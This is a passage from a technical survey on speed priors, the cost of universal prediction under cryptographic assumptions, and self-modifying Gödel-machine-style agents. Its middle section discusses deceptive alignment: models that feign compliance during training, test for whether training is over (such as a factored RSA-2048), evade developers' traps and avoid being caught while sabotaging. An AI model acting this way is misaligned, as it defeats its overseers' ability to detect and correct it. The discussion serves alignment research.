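The constant in $D_n$ depends on the source. If $D_n$ is 10 ln n and a predictor that knows μ gets one bit in ten wrong, then over a million bits that predictor makes 100,000 errors and $S_{Kt}$ makes at most about 7,700 more. Over a billion bits, the predictor makes 100 million errors and $S_{Kt}$ makes at most about 290,000 more, so this bound falls from 7.7 percent of the predictor's errors to 0.3 percent.

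The proof adapts the dominance argument for M. It shows that $S_{Kt}(x)$ is never smaller than μ(x) divided by some polynomial in n:

1. Build a decoder that turns coin flips into data with the distribution μ. The decoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the strings of each length, giving x a stretch of width μ(x). It reads the bits of its program as the binary digits of a number, and prints x once those digits place the number inside x's stretch.
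2. Every stretch contains a binary interval at least a quarter as wide. On this decoder, x therefore has a program of at most $-\log_2\mu(x)+2$ bits.
3. The decoder needs about 2n probabilities to print n bits, and it can calculate each in polynomial time. Dividing the program's weight by its run time therefore costs only a polynomial factor.
4. The logarithm of a polynomial in n is at most a constant times log n, which gives the bound on $D_n$.

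For example, each sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses has a true probability of $2^{-1000}$. A program that contains the sequence and copies it is 1,000 bits long, ignoring the few bits of the copy instruction, and takes about 1,000 steps, so it contributes about $2^{-1010}$ to $S_{Kt}$. This is about 10 bits short of the true probability, and doubling the number of tosses increases the shortfall by only one bit.

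When the sequence is deterministic, a predictor that knows μ makes no errors, so the bound reduces to $2D_n$ and $S_{Kt}$ makes only logarithmically many errors. If a program of ℓ bits prints the first n bits of the sequence in t steps, $S_{Kt}$ gives those bits a probability of at least $2^{-\ell}/t$. By the halving argument used for M, it then makes at most $\ell+\log_2 t$ errors. For a 20-bit program that takes $n^2$ steps, this is fewer than 60 errors in the first million bits, compared with a limit of 20 for M.

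### Why the proof fails for $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ on random data

For deterministic sequences, $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ does almost as well. The same argument limits it to $2\ell+\log_2 t$ errors, or fewer than 80 in the example.

For random data, the second penalty on length makes the proof's guarantee too weak to be useful. For the thousand coin tosses, the shortfall is about 1,010 bits instead of 10, and it grows in proportion to the number of tosses. The proof guarantees only that $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}(x)$ is at least the square of μ(x) divided by a polynomial. $D_n$ then includes the entropy of the data, the average number of bits needed to encode them. For a fair coin the entropy is n bits, so the theorem would allow an extra loss larger than n, which is no restriction.

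Filan and colleagues suspect that $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ lacks the guarantee. A rough calculation shows what might go wrong. Suppose a coin lands heads two times in three. If the most efficient encodings of the tosses dominate the sum, $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ weights sequences by roughly the squares of their probabilities, so it would put the odds on heads near 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. This does no harm when every wrong guess carries the same loss, because heads is the better guess at either odds. But if missing a tail carries three times the loss of missing a head, tails is the better guess at the true odds, and $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ would lead a predictor to guess heads. This is not a proof, since other programs also contribute to the sum.

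### The cost of the calculation

In phase i, the $2^\ell$ programs of each length ℓ take $2^i$ steps between them, which makes $i2^i$ for the phase. The first k phases together take

$$2^{k+1}(k-1)+2$$

steps, which is about 40 million for k = 20 and 86 trillion for k = 40.

The phases after phase k add at most $2^{-k}$ to $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}(x)$, so we can compute it to within 10 percent by running phases until $2^{-k}$ is less than a tenth of the total found. Because of the copying program, the total for an n-bit string reaches about $2^{-2n}$, apart from a polynomial factor, so a little more than 2n phases are enough. The number of steps therefore grows exponentially with n. Ignoring the polynomial factor, a 10-bit string takes 24 phases and about 770 million steps.

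For $S_{Kt}$, the part still missing shrinks much more slowly. By the end of phase k, FAST has tried none of the $2^{k+1}$ programs of k + 1 bits. Each has a weight of $2^{-(k+1)}$ before the division by run time, so these weights add up to 1. A quick program may take only the k + 1 steps needed to read it, so after the division these programs could still contribute as much as 1/(k+1). Under $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$, the second penalty on length makes them negligible.

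The number of phases that Filan and colleagues' method needs therefore grows exponentially with n, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of phases. For a 10-bit string and an accuracy of 10 percent, the method needs about 20,000 phases, and the number of steps has more than 6,000 digits. The double penalty that weakens $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ on random data also makes it much faster to compute.

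*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) prepares a speed prior for a quantum computer by cutting the long calculation short, considering only programs of a fixed length. This prior can be computed in finite time, but its values are not guaranteed to approach those of the Speed Prior.

### A sequence that defeats every fast approximation

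A better method than FAST may exist, but no method can calculate either prior in polynomial time. Suppose a program could approximate $S_{Kt}$ to within a fixed percentage in polynomial time. A second program could then build a sequence by always writing the bit that the approximation makes less likely, as in the proof that M is uncomputable.

Producing n bits this way takes n rounds of a polynomial-time calculation, so the sequence is computable in polynomial time. By the loss theorem, which also holds for close approximations of $S_{Kt}$, a predictor that uses the approximation makes only logarithmically many errors on this sequence. But the sequence is constructed so that this predictor gets every bit wrong, which is a contradiction, so the fast approximation does not exist. For $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$, the same argument works with the bound for deterministic sequences.

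Putnam's argument, with a time limit added, shows that the speed priors cannot be computed in polynomial time, because they predict every polynomial-time sequence.

### Sequences that are easy to compute

The adversarial sequence is a worst case. If a program of ℓ bits prints the first n bits of a sequence in f(n) steps, where f is a polynomial, then $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ gives those bits a probability of at least $2^{-2\ell}/f(n)$. About $2\ell+\log_2 f(n)$ phases are enough to find it, which takes roughly $2^{2\ell}f(n)\log f(n)$ steps, a number that is polynomial in n for a fixed program.

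Prediction also requires the probability of the wrong next bit, which could be far smaller and so take far longer to calculate. Filan and colleagues show that it is not too small by constructing a program that runs the original program for n bits and then prints any chosen bit. Encoding n takes about $2\log_2 n$ extra bits. Because $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ penalizes length twice, these bits lower the probability by a factor of about $n^4$, so the whole calculation still takes polynomial time. For $S_{Kt}$, the corresponding method takes exponential time even on these sequences.

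The polynomial includes a large factor, $2^{2\ell}$, which is about $10^{12}$ for a 20-bit program and $10^{60}$ for a 100-bit program. Cryptography gives reason to think this factor cannot be made small.

### Data that no efficient algorithm can predict

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. If one-way functions exist, so do secure pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but proving it would also settle whether P equals NP, which is still an open question.

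A secure pseudorandom generator might have 1,000 bits of code and a secret 256-bit seed, and print a million bits in a billion steps. The code and seed together form a 1,256-bit program for the output, so $S_{Kt}$ makes fewer than 1,300 errors on it. An efficient predictor would get about half a million bits wrong, because one that did noticeably better could be used to tell the output from coin tosses, which a secure generator rules out.

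The adversarial argument constructs a sequence that always takes longer to compute than the approximation it defeats. This leaves open the possibility that a predictor with $n^5$ steps could learn every sequence that takes $n^2$. Vladimir Vovk constructed such predictors in 1989. They run in polynomial time and learn all sources below a chosen limit on run time, provided that the description of the source uses a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. For a million data points, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, and there are only about a million 20-bit programs to consider. Pseudorandom generators rule out such predictors for longer programs, because a single generator defeats every efficient predictor, including those much slower than the generator.

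They also explain the factor $2^{2\ell}$. The seed is part of the program, so the time needed to compute $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ on the generator's output grows exponentially with the seed's length. A method that ran in time polynomial in both $\ell$ and $n$ would break the generator.

*Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) notes that if one-way functions exist, no efficient learner is universal, even one that sees polynomially many observations and is allowed a constant amount of error. The paper proves a similar result for quantum computers predicting quantum states.

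Searching for explanations is as hard as predicting. *The program is still there* (2026) considers N-bit strings that each have a fast program of about $\sqrt N$ bits. If one-way functions exist, then for some sets of these strings, every polynomial-time algorithm has at most a negligible chance of finding a fast program of even N/2 bits. For example, when N is a million, each string has a fast program of about 1,000 bits, but an efficient search would almost certainly fail to find even one of 500,000 bits.

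Secure cryptography rules out an efficient prediction method that works for every source with a short, fast program, but it still allows useful prediction. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) point out in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that today's machine-learning systems have no such universal guarantee, so their success does not conflict with secure cryptography. Weather and language may have regularities that are much easier to find than a secret seed.

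### Why prediction is like inverting a function

The connection goes back to 1990, when Impagliazzo and Levin suggested in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* that what they called universal extrapolation is feasible exactly when one-way functions do not exist. They did not state the result precisely or prove it. Hirahara and Nanashima did both in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023).

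They start from a version of M with a fixed time limit. Let $Q^t$ be the distribution of outputs when a universal machine runs for t steps on t coin flips. If a program of d bits generates the data, and t is sufficiently larger than that program's run time, $Q^t$ gives every string at least a fraction $2^{-O(d)}$ of its true probability. Solomonoff's argument therefore still applies despite the time limit, and the total prediction error over the whole sequence is of order d, as with M.

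Sampling from $Q^t$ is easy, since it only requires flipping coins and running the machine. Predicting with it is harder, because a predictor needs samples that begin with the data already observed. For 100 bits of data, getting such a sample by chance could take $2^{100}$ attempts. The alternative is to work backwards from the data to the coin flips that could have produced them, which means inverting a function that is easy to compute.

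An efficient universal predictor is possible if there are no one-way functions. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed in 1989 that, in that case, an efficient algorithm can take almost any output of an efficiently computable function and choose nearly at random among the inputs that produce it. Running the machine on these inputs gives the next bits with nearly the right probabilities. Conversely, an efficient universal predictor would break every pseudorandom generator, and without pseudorandom generators there are no one-way functions.

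The 2023 result is about average cases. Prediction time grows exponentially with the "computational depth" of the hidden information behind the data. Depth is roughly how much longer the information's shortest fast description is than its shortest description of any kind. Each extra bit of depth halves the upper limit on the probability that an efficient process will produce something so deep. The method is therefore slow on some sources, but one would rarely come across them.

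Liu and Pass proved a similar equivalence for compression in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020). One-way functions exist if and only if it is hard on average to find the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a given time.

If one-way functions did not exist, forecasting would be much easier and privacy would be harder to protect, but AIXI might still be infeasible. Hirahara and Nanashima point out that an ideal agent also has to solve optimization problems, which could remain hard even if prediction were easy.

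### From most sources to every source

*Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) shows that if an efficient algorithm could estimate the length of the shortest fast program for any string, a universal predictor could predict every efficiently generated sequence in time polynomial in the run time of its source. Efficient compression in this sense would therefore be enough for a feasible version of Solomonoff's theory. No such algorithm exists if one-way functions do, so the theorem does not remove the limits that cryptography places on prediction.

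Their main idea is to give the programs most of the history as input. The method divides the data into blocks, gives every program free access to all the finished blocks, and requires its output to match only the current, unfinished one, which is far easier than matching all the data.

This works only if describing the blocks one at a time does not take many more bits than describing them together. One-way functions can break this condition. Suppose the first block is the product of two 1,000-bit primes and the second block is one of the primes. The two primes determine both blocks, so about 2,000 bits describe them together. Describing the blocks in order takes about 2,000 bits for the product and, if factoring is hard, roughly another 1,000 for the prime. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that such increases are small under their assumption.

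*One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) finds a related gap for infinite sequences. If one-way functions exist, the length of a sequence's fast descriptions does not determine how much an efficient gambler could win by betting on its bits.

The 2025 method also needs a great deal of data. Suppose its probabilities for the next bit must be within 0.1 of the true values at nine-tenths of the positions. For a source with an $s$-bit description, the theorem then requires about $10^{11}s$ bits of data, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the ideal figure is around $1{,}000s$. A second version of the algorithm achieves the ideal figure, but its run time is a power of $t$ whose exponent grows as the permitted share of misses shrinks. Goldberg and colleagues list achieving both polynomial time and ideal data requirements as an open problem.

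### An optimal efficient predictor

Hirahara and Nanashima also found a result that needs no unproven assumption. Their predictor works as follows:

1. Divide the history into blocks of w bits.
2. Choose a program at random, give it all the finished blocks as input, and run it for t steps.
3. If its output begins with the bits of the unfinished block, use the next bit of the output as the prediction. Otherwise, choose another program.

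The number of attempts depends on w and not on the length of the history, so for a fixed w the method runs in polynomial time. They proved that it is optimal in the sense that if any efficient algorithm can predict the next bit of a source's data to a given constant accuracy, this method can too, with suitable settings for w and t.

This is because one of the random programs may itself be the good predictor. If the predictor has c bits, not knowing it in advance increases the loss by at most about c bits per block, so the extra loss per prediction is smaller with longer blocks. The method is thus a counterpart to Levin search, whose running time is bounded relative to that of any program that solves the problem.

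The algorithm also has Levin search's weakness. To come within 0.1 bits per prediction of a 100-bit predictor, w must be about 1,000. If the data look random, matching an almost complete block could then take around $2^{999}$ attempts. Hirahara and Nanashima acknowledge that the hidden constant may make the algorithm too slow for practical use. They suggest looking for a method that combines the algorithm's guarantee with the practical performance of large language models.

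### Learning labels without predicting the data

A learner that sees a series of data points can avoid the cryptographic barrier if it only has to predict a label for each point, not the points themselves. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting. For example, the points might be numbers, each labelled by whether it exceeds some unknown threshold. If an opponent chooses the numbers, even this simple rule is impossible to learn, because the opponent can keep choosing numbers in the range where the learner is still uncertain.

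Voitovych and colleagues assume instead that an unknown process with a known polynomial time limit generates the points, and that the labelling rule is fixed in advance. They construct a universal simulator, a single distribution that dominates all such processes. If one-way functions exist, nobody can efficiently sample continuations of the observed data from this distribution, but the learner needs only complete sequences drawn from scratch, which are easy to produce.

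With these samples, one algorithm learns the labels under every such process, and its error rate tends to zero. It needs a subroutine that finds a rule consistent with the labels seen so far, and its run time grows exponentially with the complexity of the class of possible rules. The points can be as unpredictable as the output of a pseudorandom generator, since the learner doesn't have to predict them.

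### The questions from 2016

Filan and colleagues asked whether their loss bounds could be improved. Their proof cannot avoid the term of order log n, because printing n bits takes at least n steps. The probability of an n-bit string under $S_{Kt}$ is therefore at most 1/n, and $D_n$ must be at least ln n. A better bound would need another kind of argument. $Q^t$ has no such term, but its user must choose the time limit in advance, whereas $S_{Kt}$ covers all polynomial time limits at once.

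Filan and colleagues also asked how to close the gap between the upper and lower limits on computing time. The cryptographic results extend the lower limit to every predictor with a comparable guarantee, but they depend on an unproven assumption and do not establish whether $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ requires exponential time or $S_{Kt}$ doubly exponential time. Filan and colleagues proposed a mixture of probability distributions that reduces each distribution's weight according to its computing time, but left open how much computation the mixture requires. The optimal predictor of 2025 serves a similar purpose but is not a mixture of this type.

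The known guarantees for $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$, Schmidhuber's original prior, are limited to deterministic data and data that come from a similar prior. Nobody appears to have settled whether it predicts random data well. If it does, it would offer the benefits of $S_{Kt}$ with a much lower known computation time.

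## Whether a penalty on run time guards against deceptive programs, 2016 to 2026

Schmidhuber introduced the Speed Prior because he thought that slow computations were unlikely to have produced the data. Since 2016 some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have studied speed priors for a different reason. They worry that a simple program that fits the data might contain an agent with goals of its own, which predicts correctly only as long as doing so serves those goals. The agent's planning takes computing time that a program without such an agent does not need, so a penalty on run time might favour the program without one.

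### Agents inside the universal prior

In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior M, which weights programs by length alone, is "malign". He gave a more concrete version in 2021, in the comments on *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* The argument runs as follows:

1. Some very short programs simulate entire worlds. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. Intelligent life may evolve in some of these worlds.
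2. The inhabitants discover that a short program could produce their world. They infer that anyone elsewhere who predicts with M gives that program some weight.
3. They work out who might use M for an important decision, and what data that person would have.
4. They make their world's output match those data, for example by arranging matter in a pattern that the program might print. Their program therefore remains among those that fit.
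5. When the decision comes, they change the output to influence the prediction.

The inhabitants have much influence only if their program's weight is comparable to that of the true explanation. If the data come from a camera, the true explanation has to specify the laws of physics and how to find the camera and read its data. Christiano thinks that picking out one camera takes many bits, and that a civilization could make its own message much easier to find. If the probability that the inhabitants try this is only 1 percent, their program's weight falls by a factor of 100, which is equivalent to adding only about 7 bits to its length.

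In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously than before, because M has no built-in assumption that a thinking being is collecting the data. Under M, the data could come from inside a star, so the true explanation needs bits to locate an inhabited planet. A civilization that wants to influence decisions considers only inhabited planets anyway. But its world must be simple, produce life fairly early, and have inhabitants who care about universes they can never visit. Wyeth guesses that M is probably not malign in practice.

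Michael Cohen objected that the inhabitants cannot know which of the machine's operations print a symbol. In his example, the machine has 80 instructions, each of which may print 0, 1 or nothing. That leaves $3^{80}$ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which the inhabitants cannot reduce however intelligent they are. Christiano replied that most of these possibilities print nothing meaningful, that the inhabitants can write their message in many places at once, and that the camera explanation also needs a rule for printing. They disagreed about the lengths of two programs, and neither could calculate those lengths.

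### What a slow program loses

Simulating a world until life evolves takes an enormous number of steps, but speed priors penalize those steps only mildly. $S_{Kt}$ divides each program's weight by its run time, so running $10^{30}$ times as long reduces a program's weight by a factor of about $2^{100}$, as much as adding a hundred bits to its length would.

The outcome therefore depends on how much longer the direct solution is. The table compares that solution with a program that is shorter but $10^{30}$ times slower.

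| Bits saved by the slow program | M favours | $S_{Kt}$ favours | $S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Slow, by $2^{40}$ | Direct, by $2^{60}$ | Direct, by $2^{20}$ |
| 80 | Slow, by $2^{80}$ | Direct, by $2^{20}$ | Slow, by $2^{60}$ |
| 150 | Slow, by $2^{150}$ | Slow, by $2^{50}$ | Slow, by $2^{200}$ |

$S_{\mathrm{Fast}}$ gives less protection than $S_{Kt}$ because it penalizes the direct solution's extra length twice. In the last row it favours the slow program more strongly than M does.

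The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about $10^{120}$ elementary operations since the Big Bang. Under $S_{Kt}$, the penalty for even that many steps would be only about 400 bits. Simulating quantum physics on an ordinary computer might take far more steps, but Christiano's argument works just as well for a world with simpler laws.

In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist objects that simulated agents cannot find anyone who uses M, because no computable world contains such a person. They might find people who use a practical predictor, but it would favour fast programs and so give little weight to the agents' own slow world. A commenter replies that influence does not require a full simulation, just as an expert who advises a government can guess how it weighs advice without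 building a copy of the government.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests that a program might also do without the simulated world, by reasoning abstractly about who might be manipulating the data and what they would want. Such a program could be both short and fast, in which case a speed prior would hardly penalize it. One reader asked how the program could know what the manipulators would write without simulating them. The suggestion needs an answer to this, though people often predict others' behaviour from a rough idea of their aims.

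### Models that know about their training

A similar worry applies to neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to improve its performance, and researchers generally think it favours simple solutions. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, considered whether a trained model might itself be an optimizer, a system that searches for ways to achieve an objective, and whether its objective might differ from the one used in training. In the case they call deceptive alignment, the model performs well to get through training, so that it can then pursue its own objective.

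*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) argues for penalizing computation because deceptive programs have to spend some of it on planning the deception. Yonadav Shavit works through this argument in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) by comparing three types of program.

| Program | What it stores | Extra work each time it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A goal close to the training goal | None |
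| Simple deceptive | The simplest possible goal | Work out that it must pass training, and what training rewards |
| Fast deceptive | Both goals and a test for whether training is over | Run the test |

A deceptive program might check whether anyone has found the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, since the developers could not fake this during training. The fast deceptive program is both longer and slower than the honest one, so any mixture of simplicity and speed favours the honest program. The simple deceptive program is shorter than the honest one but slower, so the outcome depends on how the penalty weighs bits of length against steps of run time.

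Shavit thinks that storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than working it out again, because working it out means also considering several wrong answers. If so, a moderate speed penalty is enough to guard against deception. However, $S_{Kt}$ is the wrong penalty, because it adds only one bit for each doubling of the run time. A model that runs 10 percent longer because it plans its deception is penalised by only 0.14 bits, so a goal that is one bit simpler would more than make up for it. A fixed penalty for every step would be much stricter.

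Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) estimates how much deception loses in speed and gains in simplicity. If a network performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and deciding to play along with training takes ten of them, the decision uses about 0.1 percent of the computation. Carlsmith guesses that representing a goal such as honesty takes at most a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001 percent. Since the first percentage is a thousand times the second, Carlsmith concludes that deception probably loses more in speed than it gains in simplicity.

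This comparison assumes that 1 percent of the computation matters about as much as 1 percent of the parameters. Under $S_{Kt}$, the extra 0.1 percent of run time adds 0.0014 bits to the penalty, while a millionth of a trillion parameters is a million parameters. Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy and adds that both effects could be too small to influence training.

After deciding to play along, a deceptive model must also keep checking whether it can safely act on its own goal, and Carlsmith expects this to be harder if developers set traps for it. He compares the model's position to planning a coup in a police state where the police keep staging false opportunities. Sabotaging its work during training would take still more effort, since the model would have to avoid getting caught. The amount of extra reasoning depends on how closely people supervise the model, so better supervision would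 make a given speed penalty more effective.

### The smallest circuit for a task

The strictest version of the idea accepts only the solution that needs the least computation. In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can contain a "daemon", an agent that solves the problem as a means to its own ends. A circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates, so the number of gates measures both its size and its total computation.

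Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem cannot contain a daemon, a part that pursues goals of its own. If part of a circuit works out whether to predict well, replacing that part with the answer "yes" would give a smaller circuit that could never decide to predict badly. His suspicion is difficult to prove because the planning may be thoroughly mixed with useful calculations. A daemon's code could even be encrypted, so that no efficient procedure could extract the useful part.

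A commenter pointed out that a small circuit might still pursue the wrong goal. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans want things like tasty food and friends, which used to lead to descendants. Pursuing these directly takes less thought than working out each time how to have more descendants. Christiano agreed that his intuition doesn't cover such cases. He considers them more likely than daemons but easier to deal with, because testing in a wider range of situations can reveal them, whereas a daemon would look for a situation in which nobody could catch it.

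In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argued that even minimal circuits can contain daemons. The smallest circuit for a wide range of tasks may be one that learns, by searching for a program that performs well on each new task and then running it. He pointed out that the fastest search does not generally find the fastest program. It finds one that is easy to find, which is probably a simple one, and favoring simple programs brings back the risk of deception.

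For the formal part of the argument, let C be the smallest circuit that reaches a certain average score on a set of tasks, and suppose C finds and runs a deceptive program on one of them. Now combine the tasks into one large task that begins by choosing one of them at random. C is also the smallest circuit that reaches this score on the combined task, so there is a task whose smallest circuit produces deception. As a commenter noted, the proof works for any property, not only deceptiveness. It shows only that combining tasks preserves the problem, so the argument still depends on whether the problem arises in the first place.

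Critics doubted that a penalty on run time guards against deceptive programs. They argued that if a circuit can search for a good program, a circuit with that program already built in should be faster, and for a small number of tasks a table of answers would be faster still. Hubinger replied that a table grows with every task, while a learning procedure does not. For example, if each answer takes 1,000 gates and a learning procedure takes 10 billion, the table is smaller only up to 10 million tasks. This is a good objection to the table, but a collection of well-chosen shortcuts could be smaller than both the table and the learning procedure.

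By 2021 Christiano found Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing, but still saw some hope for speed penalties. He thought that if searching under such a penalty is safe and works about as well as other methods, people could train a model to use the same kind of search internally. The people judging the model's predictions would need to understand why that search is more trustworthy, and reward the model accordingly. The difficulty is finding training processes that produce models that would use the same process themselves, which Hubinger likens to the tiling problem for self-modifying agents.

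### What a strong penalty costs

A stronger speed penalty counts more heavily against deception, but it also favours memorized answers over general rules. Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) gives the example of a program that learns to predict spheres bouncing around in a box. If the spheres collide only with their neighbours during training, the fastest program checks only for those collisions and fails as soon as the spheres mix. A simplicity prior favours the general rule that any two spheres can collide, since this takes fewer bits to state. More varied training data would correct this error, but developers cannot include every situation.

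Hubinger also cites double descent, in which a network's errors on new data fall as the network grows, rise to a peak when it is just large enough to fit the training data, and then fall again. The smallest network that fits the training data would therefore be near the peak. Double descent is weaker evidence against penalizing the number of sequential steps. Networks of very different depths can perform equally well, and a commenter noted that double descent experiments usually vary a network's width, which hardly affects the number of sequential steps.

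The human brain is some evidence that a speed penalty need not prevent general ability. It has a large memory but is slow at carrying out steps in sequence, so it has to rely on stored knowledge. Hubinger accepts this as a reason for optimism, but notes that nobody knows how much of the brain's ability is due to this feature.

In a talk the same year, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger considered two possibilities because researchers understand little about what training favours. If the result of training depends mainly on simplicity and speed, a speed penalty could make a difference. *How likely is deception alignment in practice?* (2023), a set of notes on the talk, records the objection that a speed bias "seems uncompetitive". If the result depends on the order in which a model learns things, the model may acquire a wrong goal early and begin to protect it once it understands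 training. Shavit says his argument for speed penalties does not cover the second case.

To limit the loss of ability, Shavit proposes starting with very little computing time per action and increasing it gradually until the model performs well. An honest program would then have just enough time, but a program that also had to work out why it should pretend to cooperate would not. This works only if each increase is smaller than the time the deceptive reasoning takes. If that reasoning takes ten steps, adding 100 steps at a time could give both programs enough time in the same increase.

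Memory is a further problem. A model that can store its conclusions can decide once to feign compliance during training, then retrieve that decision with almost no further computation. Shavit therefore recommends against giving models memory that lasts from one training episode to the next. This would rule out many useful systems, such as assistants that learn from previous conversations.

### Error bounds and missing measurements

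In the 2025 comments on Wyeth's post, one reader proposed the simpler safeguard of considering only programs up to a fixed length and run time. The halving argument for M still applies, so if one of these programs predicts perfectly and is 1,000 bits long, the mixture makes at most about 1,000 errors. Another reader replied that this does not exclude an agent that predicts correctly for years and then makes one harmful prediction. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to the loss bounds for M and $S_{Kt}$, which limit the number of errors but not when they occur or how much damage each one does.

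The arguments for speed penalties in neural networks are mostly informal. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* sets out several of them, with rebuttals. Shavit suggested measuring, in existing models, the resources needed to store a fact against those needed to work it out again, but did not do so. Carlsmith's figures are also guesses, and they do not fit models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If such a model performs 100 million steps in sequence and spends only ten of them on a single decision to play along, those ten are 0.00001 percent of the total. That is a tenth of the share of parameters that Carlsmith allows for the goal, which reverses his comparison.

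A more direct test would train otherwise identical models with different limits on computing time, and compare how often their behaviour changes when their inputs suggest that training is over. It would also have to measure how much each limit reduces the models' ability. Even then, as Hubinger warned in 2019, experiments on existing models may miss behaviour that appears only in more capable ones.

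## Self-modifying agents that use tests instead of proofs, 2024 to 2026

Steunebrink's interpreter gave a program access to its own running code, but nobody built a searcher that could prove a change was worthwhile. Since 2024, several groups have used the Gödel machine's name for systems that require no such proof. In these systems, a large language model proposes a change to the program that controls it, and the system scores the modified program on test tasks.

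These programs, called agents, consist of ordinary code, usually in Python, that sends instructions to a language model and carries out the commands the model returns. The systems described here modify only this code and do not retrain the language model, which does most of the problem-solving.

### Gödel Agent

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, let an agent rewrite itself while it runs. It has four basic actions. It can read its own code from the computer's memory, test its present method on practice problems, replace parts of the code, and call itself again to continue. The replaceable parts include the routine that chooses improvements. If π is the method for solving tasks, I the improvement routine, r the latest score and g the goal, each step has the form

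$$\pi_{t+1},\,I_{t+1}=I_t(\pi_t,\,I_t,\,r_t,\,g)$$

so the improvement routine produces its own successor. No fixed rule determines whether a change stays. The language model sees the new score and may continue, try something else or restore an earlier version.

In the main experiments, GPT-4o proposed the changes and the weaker GPT-3.5 answered the test questions. The agent's initial method asked the model to reason step by step, and each run allowed up to 30 rounds of changes. The table gives the scores in percent. Meta Agent Search is an earlier method in which a fixed program designs new agents.

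| Benchmark | Starting method | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 64.2 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 28.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.4 | 69.6 | 70.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.2 | 34.6 | 34.9 |

Gödel Agent's lead over Meta Agent Search clearly exceeds the margin of error only in mathematics, but Gödel Agent cost about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search.

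On the Game of 24, a number puzzle, the agent failed six times to improve how it used the language model. It then wrote an ordinary search program instead, which solved every puzzle. Other changes were much worse. In one run on the mathematics problems, the solver from the sixth round of changes no longer used the language model. It added up all the numbers in a problem if the text contained "sum" or "total", and answered 0 if it found none of its keywords.

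Such mistakes were common but usually temporary. The score fell at some point in 92 of 100 trials on the mathematics problems. Fourteen trials ended with a lower score than the starting method's, and four stopped unexpectedly, typically when the agent had damaged its own improvement routine.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that proving a change beneficial is impossible in practice for systems of this kind. Even an additional tool may help one language model and confuse another. Their system therefore keeps an archive of agents and repeats the following steps:

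1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Let another language model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task the parent failed and suggest one general improvement.
3. Let the parent write this improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A child does not have to score higher than its parent to enter the archive. The scores matter when the system chooses the next parent. Each agent's chance is proportional to

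$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solved half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solved 20 percent. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are almost equal. This leaves room for changes that pay off only later. The ancestors of the best agent in one experiment included two that scored lower than their own parents.

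Only the agents' code can change. The language models, the archive, the formula for choosing parents and the test tasks all stay fixed.

Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes to the agents and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks. The first agent could only run commands and view or overwrite whole files. The table shows the best scores after 80 rounds, in percent, on the subsets of tasks used in the experiment.

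| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Initial agent writes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to self-improvement. In this version the initial agent writes all the changes, so the agents improve but the system gets no better at improving them. The full system scored 11 points higher on SWE-bench, which suggests that later agents wrote better changes than the first one could. However, a run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 with the full system and about $10,000 with this version, so part of the gap may come from the extra spending.

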